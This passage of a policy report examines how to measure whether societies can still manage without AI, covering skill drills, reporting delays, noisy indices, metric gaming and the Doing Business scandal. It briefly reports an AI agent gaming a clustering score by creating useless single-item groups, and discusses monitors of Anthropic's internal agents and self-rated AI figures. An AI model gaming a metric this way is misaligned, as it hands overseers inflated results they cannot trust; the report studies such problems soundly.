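- Places for deliberation: whether a named group has the authority to suspend the system, and how long it took to reach a decision the last time it practised.

These are used to estimate how long it would take to restore the service, a number managers can understand without any theory. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week, and an official working alone can assess 40. The office needs 25 officials to keep up without AI. It has 12 with the right job title, but only eight have recently passed an unaided test. Those eight can assess 320 claims a week, or 32%, so the backlog grows by 680 every week.

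If the office takes 26 weeks to recruit and train the other 17 officials, about 17,700 claims will be waiting by then. The full 25 would only just keep up with new claims, so the backlog would never shrink. Clearing it within another year would take about nine more people (17,700 / 52 / 40 = 8.5). A count of job titles would not have shown this.

The estimate depends on guesses about speed and training time, and the office can check them with a drill. It could switch the AI off for a randomly chosen team one day a month and record how many claims the team finishes, how many it gets right and which steps fail. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend a similar routine for hospitals, with regular periods of work or simulation without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

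In a one-day drill, staff can postpone difficult cases until the system returns, and they don't have to deal with a growing backlog. The office should therefore run at least one drill that lasts several weeks in one branch, with extra staff on call to protect claimants. It should also check whether the team can get at its own records, because some may exist only inside the AI supplier's software.

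Real outages test what drills leave out. In May 2021, criminals encrypted the computer systems of Ireland's public health service, and staff across the country went back to pen and paper. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service did not restore 99% of its applications until 21 September, 130 days after the attack. This was a failure of ordinary software, not AI, but it shows that recovery can take months even after the means to recover are available. Many staff had presumably worked with paper before, and a ward whose staff had never done so would probably have coped less well.

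Organisations can use smaller interruptions in the same way. When Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the interruption was an unplanned test for its customers, and any that recorded their output before, during and after it have useful data. But most could switch to another model, so such an interruption measures how easily a customer can replace a supplier, not whether its staff can manage without AI. A tracker should record these two measures separately.

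### Decide which lost skills matter

One objection is that none of this matters as long as AI remains available. People who can't do long division use calculators, and nobody thinks they have lost control of their lives. The evidence supports this for many skills. According to Margondai and colleagues, two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. AI can also be better than the skill it replaces. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard readings, and cut the screen-reading workload by 44%. Making radiologists work without AI to keep them in practice could lead to more deaths if AI-supported screening prevents them, which the trial didn't measure.

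The objection is weaker when a society wants to change course. Even if AI in general stays available, people may want to replace a particular system that has become unfair, too expensive or subject to a foreign government. To do that, they need to notice that something is wrong, judge the alternatives and keep essential services running during the change. A skill that helps with none of these tasks can disappear without reducing retained choice.

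For the benefits office, that means officials can safely forget how to format a decision letter, but some of them still need to know how to tell whether a claim meets the legal conditions. Without that knowledge, the office can't detect a faulty system or decide whether a new one is better. Pilots in the 2014 study lost similar abilities, which is a reason to test these first.

Not everyone needs to be able to do the work without AI. A hospital that wants to replace its polyp-detection system needs enough doctors with good unaided detection to compare the old system with the new one, and enough to examine urgent patients while engineers make the switch. The other doctors can work with AI all day. The number needed depends on the service. An emergency department may need someone on every shift, while a tax office could manage with a small team that trains others when needed.

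The skilled group also has to be independent of the system it would judge. If every doctor in the hospital learned to recognise polyps from the same AI system, they may have learned to overlook the polyps it misses. They could pass a test that used the system's findings as the correct answers and still be unable to tell that a competing system was better. The test therefore needs answers from another source, such as laboratory results or a second examination by doctors who trained elsewhere.

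## Allow for the delay between a change and its reading

Suppose a benefits office stops teaching recruits to assess claims without AI in January 2027. Recruits need two years before they handle difficult claims, so no test could show a gap before January 2029. The office takes nine months to mark the tests and publish the results, and another 15 months to agree on new training and start it. By then it is January 2031, and four years of recruits have not been taught to assess claims without AI.

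Those four years contain three separate delays:

1. From the cause to a measurable effect: 24 months.
2. From the effect to a published figure: nine months.
3. From the figure to a response: 15 months.

Better statistics can shorten only the second delay. The first depends on the subject and can be short for computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip when its maker books the sale, on delivery to the immediate customer, and the chip may start running weeks or months later. The third depends mostly on preparation. It lasted days for Claude Fable 5, but the EU's duties on developers went unenforced for a year.

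### Check each source's calendar

| Indicator | Source | Updated | Latest period covered | Delay after the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Epoch Capabilities Index | No fixed schedule | To 1 September 2026 | Under a month |
| Compute ownership | Epoch AI | Quarterly data | Last quarter of 2025 | Under four months |
| Compute use | Epoch AI | One release so far, on 3 September 2026 | End of 2025 | Eight months |
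| Democracy | V-Dem | Yearly, in March | 2025 | Two to three months |
| State capacity | World Bank | Yearly | 2024 | Over 11 months |
| Delegation | Anthropic Economic Index | Several times a year, no fixed dates | Spring 2026 | One to two months |
| Skill without AI | Separate studies, such as the Polish colonoscopy study | No schedule | Early 2022 | Over three years |

The fastest sources are also the least certain to continue. Anthropic, for example, has no obligation to publish another edition of its index. V-Dem and the World Bank are slower but have published for many years.

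Switching to another democracy index would not shorten the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) compiles several indices. Between its April 2025 and August 2026 versions, the Freedom House, Economist Intelligence Unit and Bertelsmann indices each advanced by only one edition. V-Dem has a dataset that dates changes within the year, but it comes out in the same annual release.

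### Work out how old the information is

A yearly figure describes the whole year, so on average its information dates from the middle of it. If the index for 2025 appears in early March 2026, the average age of its information on release is:

6 months (half the year covered) + 2 months (publication delay) = 8 months

The next edition appears 12 months later, so the information is about 20 months old when somebody finally replaces it.

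This fits V-Dem's standard yearly data, which V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as an average over the days of the year. A V-Dem release statement instead says the scores describe the situation on 31 December, which would cut the ages to about two and 14 months. The World Bank's figures are older either way. Jiang and colleagues scheduled the 2024 scores for release on 15 December 2025, when the information in them was over 17 months old. It will be over 29 months old if the next edition comes out a year later.

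These months matter more the faster AI changes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the length of task AI can complete doubling every four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, and Anthropic estimated roughly four in June. At that rate, the length doubles twice in 8 months and five times in 20. Just before a new V-Dem release, the newest available data would therefore describe a time when AI could complete tasks only 1/32 as long as it can now.

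The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That gives between 1.8 and 5.6 doublings.

It is less certain that the trend carries over to real work. METR's chart mostly covers tasks with checkable results, and Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart implies. Even if task length doubled only every eight months, the yearly index would be between one and 2.5 doublings behind, which is still a lot for a measure meant to give warning.

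The same delay can also leave a reading more out of date than it used to. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, a year-old reading would be as out of date as a two-year-old one was before. METR published that estimate a week after its assessment ended, so the second delay can be very short when evaluators work inside a company.

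Some parts of an index are older than its date suggests. V-Dem's experts score election-specific questions, such as the extent of fraud, only in election years. The 2025 American scores on these questions therefore describe the 2024 elections, so their stability is not evidence about 2025. Any damage since those elections could first appear in the scores for 2026, due around March 2027. The World Bank similarly carries a source's last result forward when that source publishes only every few years.

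### Allow for noise

An up-to-date reading can still be too imprecise to show a change. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the usual rate. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

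Noise can add years to the delay in detecting a slow decline. Suppose the yearly readings of an index out of 100 have a standard error of 5 points, close to the standard error of V-Dem's score for the United States. The true value has been steady for a long time, then starts to fall by 2 points a year. A tracker raises the alarm the first time a reading is more than a set distance below the old level.

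| Alarm if the reading falls by more than | Chance of a false alarm in ten years without any decline | Year by which the alarm has probably sounded | True loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 82% | 2 | 4 points |
| 10 points | 21% | 4 | 8 points |
| 15 points | 1% | 7 | 14 points |

A more reliable warning takes longer. Waiting for two readings in a row that are more than 5 points down works about as well as the 10-point rule. It has an 18% chance of a false alarm and probably gives a warning in year 4. Halving the error makes the warning both more reliable and faster, but it requires about four times as many independent sources, and at a 21% false alarm rate the warning comes only a year earlier.

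The calculation assumes that errors are independent from year to year. If the same experts make the same mistake every year, the mistake cancels out when a country is compared with its own past, so a decline shows sooner.

A decline can take many years to detect in the World Bank's data. Between 2004 and 2024, Government Effectiveness scores fell in about 35% of economies, but Jiang and colleagues found a statistically significant decline in only about 0.5%, or roughly one economy. Their test requires the 90% intervals for the two years not to overlap. For a score based on nine sources, the standard error is about 0.32, so the score has to fall by about 1.05 (2 × 1.64 × 0.32). A country losing 0.05 a year would take 21 years to reach that threshold. Testing the difference directly at the same level of confidence would cut that to about 15 years.

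Carrying old results forward also makes the scores more precise but slower to reflect a change. Without it, standard errors in the 2024 scores would be 3% to 8% larger on average.

Revisions make past warnings look better than they were. V-Dem lets its experts change earlier ratings when they learn more, so a decline that is obvious in today's data may not have been visible at the time. Anyone testing whether an indicator would have given warning should use the figures as first published, and so should keep a copy of every edition.

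### Set the alarm before the point of no return

If a loss is easy to undo, a late reading costs only the damage done in the meantime. If it becomes permanent below some level, the alarm has to sound early enough to cover all the remaining delays:

alarm level = point of no return + loss per year × (age of the reading + time to respond)

Suppose the benefits office has 100 officials and needs at least 60 who can work without AI, because a smaller group couldn't both keep up with claims and train the others. It loses five of those officials a year to retirement. Its test results are a year old when published and almost two years old by the time the next ones appear, and changing recruitment and training takes two years. The alarm level is therefore 60 + 5 × (2 + 2) = 80. If the office waited for a reading of 60, it might have only 40 such officials left by the time its new training worked.

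Nobody knows exactly where the point of no return is, so the office should use the higher end of the plausible range and add the test's margin of error.

Setting the alarm this early will cause more false alarms, but they may be worth the money. If an unnecessary round of training costs $200,000 and rebuilding a lost skill costs $4 million, training saves money on average whenever the chance of a real decline is above 5%. Under the 5-point rule in the table, the office would have a false alarm about once every six years, costing an average of about $32,000 a year.

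The argument is weaker when the response is hard to reverse, such as breaking up a company or banning a system that people rely on. Managers also come to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. A sensible compromise is to plan a limited response to the first alarm, such as an extra drill or a pause in new contracts, and to keep drastic responses for stronger evidence. Agreeing on these responses beforehand also shortens the third delay.

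### Use early signs, and know how well they predict

A tracker can also monitor the causes of a loss instead of waiting for its effects. Nobody seems to have tested the signs below against later readings, so the last column is a judgement based on how each sign works.

| Indicator | Early sign | Typical lead | How well it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Pending mergers | Months | Well for formal ownership, but poorly for other kinds of dependence |
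| Computing power | Chip orders and long contracts | Months to years | Well for direction, less well for size |
| State and democracy | Bills that weaken courts, regulators or the press; technical staff leaving | Months to years | Moderately, because many bills fail |
| Delegation | Changes in default settings | Days to months | Well for new users, less well for experienced ones |
| Skill without AI | Trainee numbers | Five to ten years | Well as an upper limit |

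Contracts are probably the strongest of these signs because they commit money. Anthropic's purchase commitments, for example, jumped in the first half of 2026, a period that Epoch's ownership series did not yet cover. But a contract that either side can end at short notice is a much weaker sign than a firm multi-year one.

Pending mergers can collapse, as OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf did in 2025. Tracking them also does not show when a developer stays formally separate but comes to depend on a rival's chips or models.

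Defaults matter because many people never change them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees at an American company were in its pension plan after joining became the default, compared with fewer than half before. The effect may weaken with experience. For example, experienced Claude Code users often turn off its default of asking for approval.

The number of trainees the office takes on now limits how many experienced officials it can have in ten years, and later effort can't raise that limit. If the office needs 25 officials with ten years' unaided experience in 2036, and 30% of recruits leave within ten years, it has to start training at least 36 in 2026 (25 / 0.7). It could still fall short, because the trainees may spend those years accepting an AI system's recommendations.

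An early sign gives more time to respond but is a less accurate predictor. If the expected change follows a sign 70% of the time, and that change reduces retained choice 60% of the time, the sign is followed by a loss only 42% of the time. That makes it a good reason to run a drill or ask for more data, but a poor reason for a ban.

### Don't count on early-warning statistics

Some losses may come suddenly. An emergency department might manage with its last few experienced nurses for years, then have to close at night when one of them leaves. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistical signs of such shifts. The best known is that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

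In the simplest model, a fraction *a* of this month's deviation from normal remains next month, and a new random shock adds to it. If the shocks have variance s², the variance of the deviations is:

s² / (1 − a²)

When *a* is 0.5, the variance is 1.33s². When recovery slows and *a* reaches 0.9, the variance is 5.26s², about four times as large, and each reading is more similar to the previous one. A rise in the variance or in the similarity between successive readings might therefore give warning before the average has moved much.

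In at least one controlled test, warning signs appeared more than a year before a change in a lake's food web was complete. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues, in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), gradually added predatory fish to the lake until its food web changed, and compared it with an untouched lake nearby.

Results from ordinary monitoring data are much worse. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (2016), Sarah Burthe and colleagues checked 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. Rising variance correctly signalled an abrupt change in only 9% of cases. In 53%, variance rose but no abrupt change followed, and in 38%, an abrupt change came without a rise in variance.

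These statistics need many precise readings taken while the system changes slowly. With ten yearly readings, the margin of error around an *a* of 0.5 is about 0.5 in either direction, so a tracker couldn't distinguish it from 0.9. V-Dem would need decades to supply enough data. Variance can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a change of experts. A shift caused by an outside shock, such as a supplier withdrawing its model overnight, may come with no warning in the earlier data.

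Daily data on AI use or chip rental prices might cover a long enough period for such tests, but the people running a tracker would first need a reason to believe that the system has a tipping point. Measuring recovery directly is simpler for an office or hospital. If a branch took two weeks to return to normal speed after last year's drill without AI and five weeks after this year's, its managers have a warning that doesn't depend on a statistical model, and they can ask the staff what took longer.

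## Guard the indicators against gaming

An alarm level works only while nobody gains by keeping the reading above it. If the benefits office's budget depends on having 80 officials who can work without AI, its managers can train more officials or, more cheaply, make the test easier.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, and added that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably made the point first. This distortion matters here because managers who design all their training around the test make the training worse as well as the figures less reliable.

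### Know how a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can distort a measure when people optimize for it: selection on noise, extreme values, confused causes and deliberate manipulation. The first three can occur without dishonesty.

Every score combines what it is meant to measure with some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also tends to pick the luckiest. Suppose a ministry wants the branch that is best at unaided work to train the others. The branches' true averages vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test's error has the same standard deviation. On average, half of a branch's lead over 80 is luck, so a branch that scores 92 probably has a true average of about 86.

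A few very large errors do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. If two of 200 branches got the questions in advance and scored 100, the ministry would choose those two as trainers, even though branches that need to cheat are probably worse than average.

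A target can look like good management even when it rests on a mistake about causes. Offices that often overrule bad AI recommendations tend to have staff with the experience to manage without AI. A manager who notices the link might order everyone to overrule at least 5% of recommendations. The office would meet this target without gaining any experience, and it would probably refuse some valid claims.

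Deliberate manipulation involves someone whose aims differ from those of whoever sets the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A government that subsidized every new frontier developer could get a similar result, because a large company could spin off a team, give it a copy of its model and collect the subsidy.

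### Expect old links to break at the extremes

People trust an indicator because it tracked the thing they care about in past data. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why this link can fail at extreme values.

One is that the past data covered too narrow a range to show the link's true shape. Suppose an office has handed between 0% and 20% of its casework to AI, and its officials' unaided accuracy has followed this curve, where *d* is the percentage handed over:

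accuracy = 80 − 0.005 × d²

At 20%, accuracy has dropped to 78%. Within the range of the data, a straight line through the two endpoints is never off by more than half a percentage point, so no realistic test would detect the curve. At 90%, the line predicts 71% accuracy, but the curve gives about 40%.

The other reason is that the process behind the data changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Similarly, high ratings for government services used to imply trained staff, but the imagined tax office that handed its assessments to AI would get better ratings even as it lost its trained inspectors to retirement.

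Democracy scores may have the same problem. A ruler who ignores a lost election has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did the policing and paperwork, a country's record of clean elections might be a less reliable guide to whether voters could remove the next government.

Statistical tests on old data can't detect such a break, because no country in the data had gone through the change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. The remedy is to keep testing the link directly, starting with the offices that use AI most. If highly rated ministries with little AI can restore a service by hand in six weeks, and equally rated ministries with a lot of AI need 30, the rating no longer measures what it used to.

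AI systems can also push a measure to its extreme faster than people would. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an AI agent was asked to improve a system that sorted items into a hierarchy of groups, and it scored higher when the items in each group were similar. The agent raised its score by making ever more groups, until those at the lower levels held single items and were useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added another measure of usability, but none of 15 runs met all three usability criteria at once. An office that asks an AI system to improve its ratings could likewise end up with higher ratings that mean little, even if no one intended to cheat.

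### Learn from the end of Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017 the Bank was trying to raise more capital from its member governments, including China, whose officials had complained about its ranking of 78th. The draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th.

The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), aides to the Bank's president had the team recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons and asked the team to try using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but that would have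 raised other countries too. A few of the team's leaders then looked for data points open to "reasonable question" and changed three, which raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes Georgieva's statement that she disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. In October 2021, when she led the International Monetary Fund, its board said the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. Machen and colleagues found no proof that the president had ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

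In the draft of *Doing Business 2020*, Jordan was the most improved country and Saudi Arabia came second. The Bank official in charge sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms, and the employee confirmed the data. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score enough to put it ahead of Jordan. Machen and colleagues concluded that the likely motives included rewarding Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for advice, partly on how to improve its results in the report. They also found that the same official had the team ignore three reforms in Azerbaijan because he distrusted its government.

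In its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020), the World Bank acknowledged reports of irregular data changes in both editions, almost three years after the changes to China's data. On 16 September 2021, it announced the end of the series (World Bank, 2021).

Several features made the index easy to manipulate:

- The ranking magnified small changes. Less than one point was worth seven places, so a few defensible-looking adjustments were enough.
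- The Bank had other business with the countries it ranked. It needed their capital and sold them advice.
- Senior managers saw the rankings before publication, while there was still time to change them.
- Important rules were unwritten. Staff said that a late change of method broke Bank policy, but none of them could produce the rule.
- Staff were afraid to object. Some had short-term contracts that their right to stay in the United States depended on, and they raised concerns with the department's managers only after the official had left.

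Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition of the rankings, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had expressed deep concern beforehand about how easily people could manipulate them.

### Expect governments to respond to rankings

Governments care about rankings, which tempts people to manipulate the rankings but can also do good. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2015 that countries were more likely to criminalize human trafficking once the US State Department had begun to rate their efforts against it.

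But passing a law is also the easiest response. In a 2015 study of *Doing Business*, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared how long official procedures should take with how long firms said they took, and found little relationship between the two. A government could climb the ranking by shortening a procedure on paper, even if firms waited just as long.

Some governments made the ranking itself the goal. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree that Russia should rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and it stood 28th in the 2020 edition. The Bank collected data from only two cities in each of the largest countries, including Russia, so a government could gain places without changing anything elsewhere.

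The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) makes the harsher claim that the ranking pushed governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors. The Oakland Institute campaigned against the index, so its account is partisan, but the index did reward lighter regulation. An index of retained choice could have similar side effects. For example, if it gave points for every frontier developer, a government might relax safety rules to attract one.

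When management ended *Doing Business*, the Bank's own evaluators were finishing a study of how governments used it. The study, *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, presents its recommendations as general lessons because governments also base reforms on many other global indicators.

### Look for the cheapest way to improve each reading

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a measure, which means imagining how people would cheat before adopting it. For the five indicators, the cheapest methods are fairly easy to guess:

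| Indicator | Cheap way to improve the reading | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | A leader licenses its model to a nominally separate company | The second company stops improving when its licence ends |
| Computing power | An owner moves chips to affiliates, or sells them and leases them back | A record of who can switch the chips off |
| State and democracy | A parliament passes a strict AI law but gives the regulator no staff | The number of inspections and orders each year |
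| Delegation | An official signs every automated decision | Planted errors |
| Skill without AI | Staff rehearse only the kinds of claim in the test | Results on unfamiliar claims |

Small changes on paper can shift these indicators substantially. Google's 25% share of the world's computing power contributes 625 points to an ownership concentration index of about 1,228. If Google put half its chips in an affiliate that the data treated as independent, the two 12.5% shares would contribute only 312.5 points. The index would fall to about 916 and the effective number of owners would rise from 8.1 to 10.9, though control of the chips would not have changed.

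People may also want a reading to look worse. A developer resisting regulation benefits from appearing to be one of many competitors, but when raising money it benefits from appearing far ahead. People tracking the indicators therefore can't correct for errors by assuming they all point in one direction.

### Treat companies' own figures as claims

This problem is worst for delegation, because most of the data comes from the companies that sell the AI systems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside companies. That is reasonable, but relying on internal evidence leaves outsiders with whatever companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy,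 voluntary releases".

Accurate figures can still make a company look better than it is. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks 100% of the actions of Anthropic's internal agents before they take effect, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The 100% figure therefore covers only automated checks. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

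Another difficulty is that Claude did the rating behind the 26% figure for the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads". The February figure provides a partial check. If Claude tended to wrongly rate tasks as "leads", some of February's tasks should have received that rating too, but the share was under 1%. This check works only if the same model rated both months in the same way. It also provides little evidence about borderline tasks, which were probably more common by August.

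*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on using AI models to judge search engines, warns that systems tuned to please one AI judge may do worse by other measures or in real use. It proposes combining several measures with human labels.

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a company has missed or played down. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought showed little about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also wrote an *Updated Review* that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the exchange had some effect. But the risk report and both reviews covered only Claude Opus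 4.6 and weaker models, not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

An audit of a delegation figure would need:

- a random sample of tasks that the auditors draw themselves from the full records
- people who rate the sample without seeing the AI system's ratings
- the exact definitions, prompts and model version behind the published figure, so that the auditors can run it again
- the right to publish a disagreement without the company's approval
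- funding that does not depend on the result.

Sampling is easier for auditors than getting access. If they re-rated 300 tasks, their estimate of a 26% share would have a margin of error of about five points, small enough to detect a serious exaggeration. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. That could meet the first three needs, but it would not guarantee the right to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

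### Compare the defences and their costs

| Defence | Works best against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources for one quantity | Manipulation of a single source | Money, and false comfort if the sources copy each other |
| Unannounced tests | Rehearsal | Disruption to the public |
| Independent collection | Selective reporting | Less inside knowledge, and access that the subject may withdraw |
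| Rotating measures | Training for the test | A broken time series |
| Separating those who measure from those who are rewarded | Pressure on staff | Lost expertise, and a need for secure funding |

Combining several sources limits the effect of an error in any one of them. In the standard form of the World Bank's governance model, if all the sources are equally accurate, an error of one unit in one of nine sources moves a country's score by 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. With four sources, it moves the score by 0.2. More sources don't help if somebody edits the result, as the *Doing Business* team did when it changed its own tables. Machen and colleagues recommended publishing the underlying data, which lets outsiders repeat the calculation.

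Adding more measures doesn't always prevent gaming. Manheim points out that testing students in more subjects does nothing about cheating if they can cheat in all of them. Thomas and Uminsky, in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), recommend combining a set of metrics with qualitative accounts. An official's description of a typical day, for example, is harder to fake than another number.

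Unannounced tests work best for measuring skills, because nobody can rehearse for a particular date. But some claimants' cases take longer on the day of the test, and a hospital may be able to run such a test safely only in simulation.

Keeping the questions secret has a similar effect, but Manheim notes that it wears off as people work out what the test covers. He suggests using a secret measure once and then changing it, which makes results hard to compare from year to year. Keeping half the test the same and replacing the other half every year partly solves the comparison problem. If officials improve by eight points on the 20 repeated claims and by two points on the 20 new ones, about six of the eight points probably come from familiarity with the test.

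Choosing measures at random can also help. A ministry could publish ten measures and draw three by lot at the end of the year to decide which ones count. Managers would gain less from gaming any one measure, but those who did well on the seven not drawn would reasonably call the system unfair.

Keeping the people who produce the scores separate from those who benefit from them would have done the most to protect *Doing Business*, but it is also the hardest defence to arrange. The World Bank still publishes governance scores for the governments that own it. A university project such as V-Dem is more independent of the governments it scores, but it depends on grants, which can end. An AI company's own staff understand its records better than any outsider, so an auditor who never works with them will miss things. An auditor who works with them for years may come to share their view.

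A tracker can reduce the pressure on all of these defences by rewarding verification instead of high scores. A ministry would lose money for refusing an unannounced drill, and a company's figure would appear as "unverified" until auditors had re-rated a sample. Neither would gain from a higher score. But people might then pay less attention to the results, since governments responded to the *Doing Business* ranking largely because they wanted to climb it.

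## Combine the indicators without hiding a failure

A minister who receives five separate readings will want to know whether they are good or bad overall. The usual answer is a composite index, a single number that combines several indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the work into ten steps, from defining what to measure to designing the charts. The result depends heavily on the middle steps, in which the builder puts the indicators on one scale, weights them, combines them and tests how much those choices matter.

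Suppose two societies have the following scores, where 1 is best:

| Indicator | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Computing power | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| State and democracy | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Decisions that people still settle | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Skill without AI | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

Society B has the same average as Society A. It has plenty of AI suppliers, many owners of computing power and honest elections, but hardly anyone there could do the work without AI. Like Timor-Leste in the earlier example, it could vote to replace an unfair AI system but might not manage to do it.

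### Put the indicators on one scale

A pass rate and a number of developers can't be averaged until they are in the same units. The commonest method sets a floor and a top for each indicator:

score = (value − floor) / (top − floor)

Suppose the skill indicator is the share of officials who pass an unaided test, 76% in A and 43% in B. With a floor of 40% and a top of 100%, the scores are 0.60 and 0.05, as in the table. Other limits would be just as easy to defend, and they change which society comes out ahead:

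| Floor and top for the pass rate | A's skill score | B's skill score | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 40% and 100% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40% and 80% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Each limit therefore needs a reason. The United Nations Development Programme sets the floor for life expectancy at 20 years in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. It chose 20 because no country in the 20th century had a lower figure, according to its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). For the skill indicator, the floor could be the pass rate below which drills show that an office can't restore its service.

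Some indices avoid choosing limits by ranking countries or by using the best and worst values in the data. Ranking discards the distances between countries, and limits taken from the data can move when one unusual country joins. Both methods can also hide a decline that all countries share, as the World Bank's old governance scores would have.

### Say what the weights trade

Most composite indices weight every indicator equally. The OECD notes that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it may hide the lack of any basis for choosing them.

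The weights are easier to judge in ordinary units. On the 40%-to-100% scale, a tenth of a point of skill is six percentage points on the pass rate. If the scale for developers runs from 0 to 10, a tenth of a point is one developer. An equally weighted average then treats one more frontier developer as fully making up for six fewer officials in every hundred who can work without AI, a trade few people would accept if asked.

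In the two-society example, the weights alone decide the ranking. If B's two weak indicators share a combined weight *w* equally, B's average is:

0.9 − 0.75 × w

Society A's average is always 0.60, so B scores higher when *w* is below 40% and lower when it is above. Equal weights put *w* at exactly 40%, where the two societies tie.

The choice of weights also changes real rankings. The OECD handbook applies several weighting methods to an index of countries' technological achievement. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights but second when the weights come from experts comparing the indicators in pairs, because those comparisons give technology exports and university enrolment in science more than 20% of the weight each.

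Another method gives each expert a budget of points to divide among the indicators. The OECD recommends it for at most 10 to 12 indicators, and warns that experts may give more points to whatever they think governments have neglected than to what matters most. That would be a risk here, since an expert alarmed about lost skills might give that indicator half the points in 2026 and far fewer after a successful training programme.

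### Decide whether strength can make up for weakness

The averages so far are arithmetic means, which add the scores and divide by five. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.05)^(1/5) = 0.39

A third option is to report only the lowest score.

| Rule | A | B | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | Strength in one place fully makes up for weakness in another |
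| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.39 | Strength makes up for weakness only in part, and less so the deeper the weakness |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.05 | Strength elsewhere never makes up for the weakest point |

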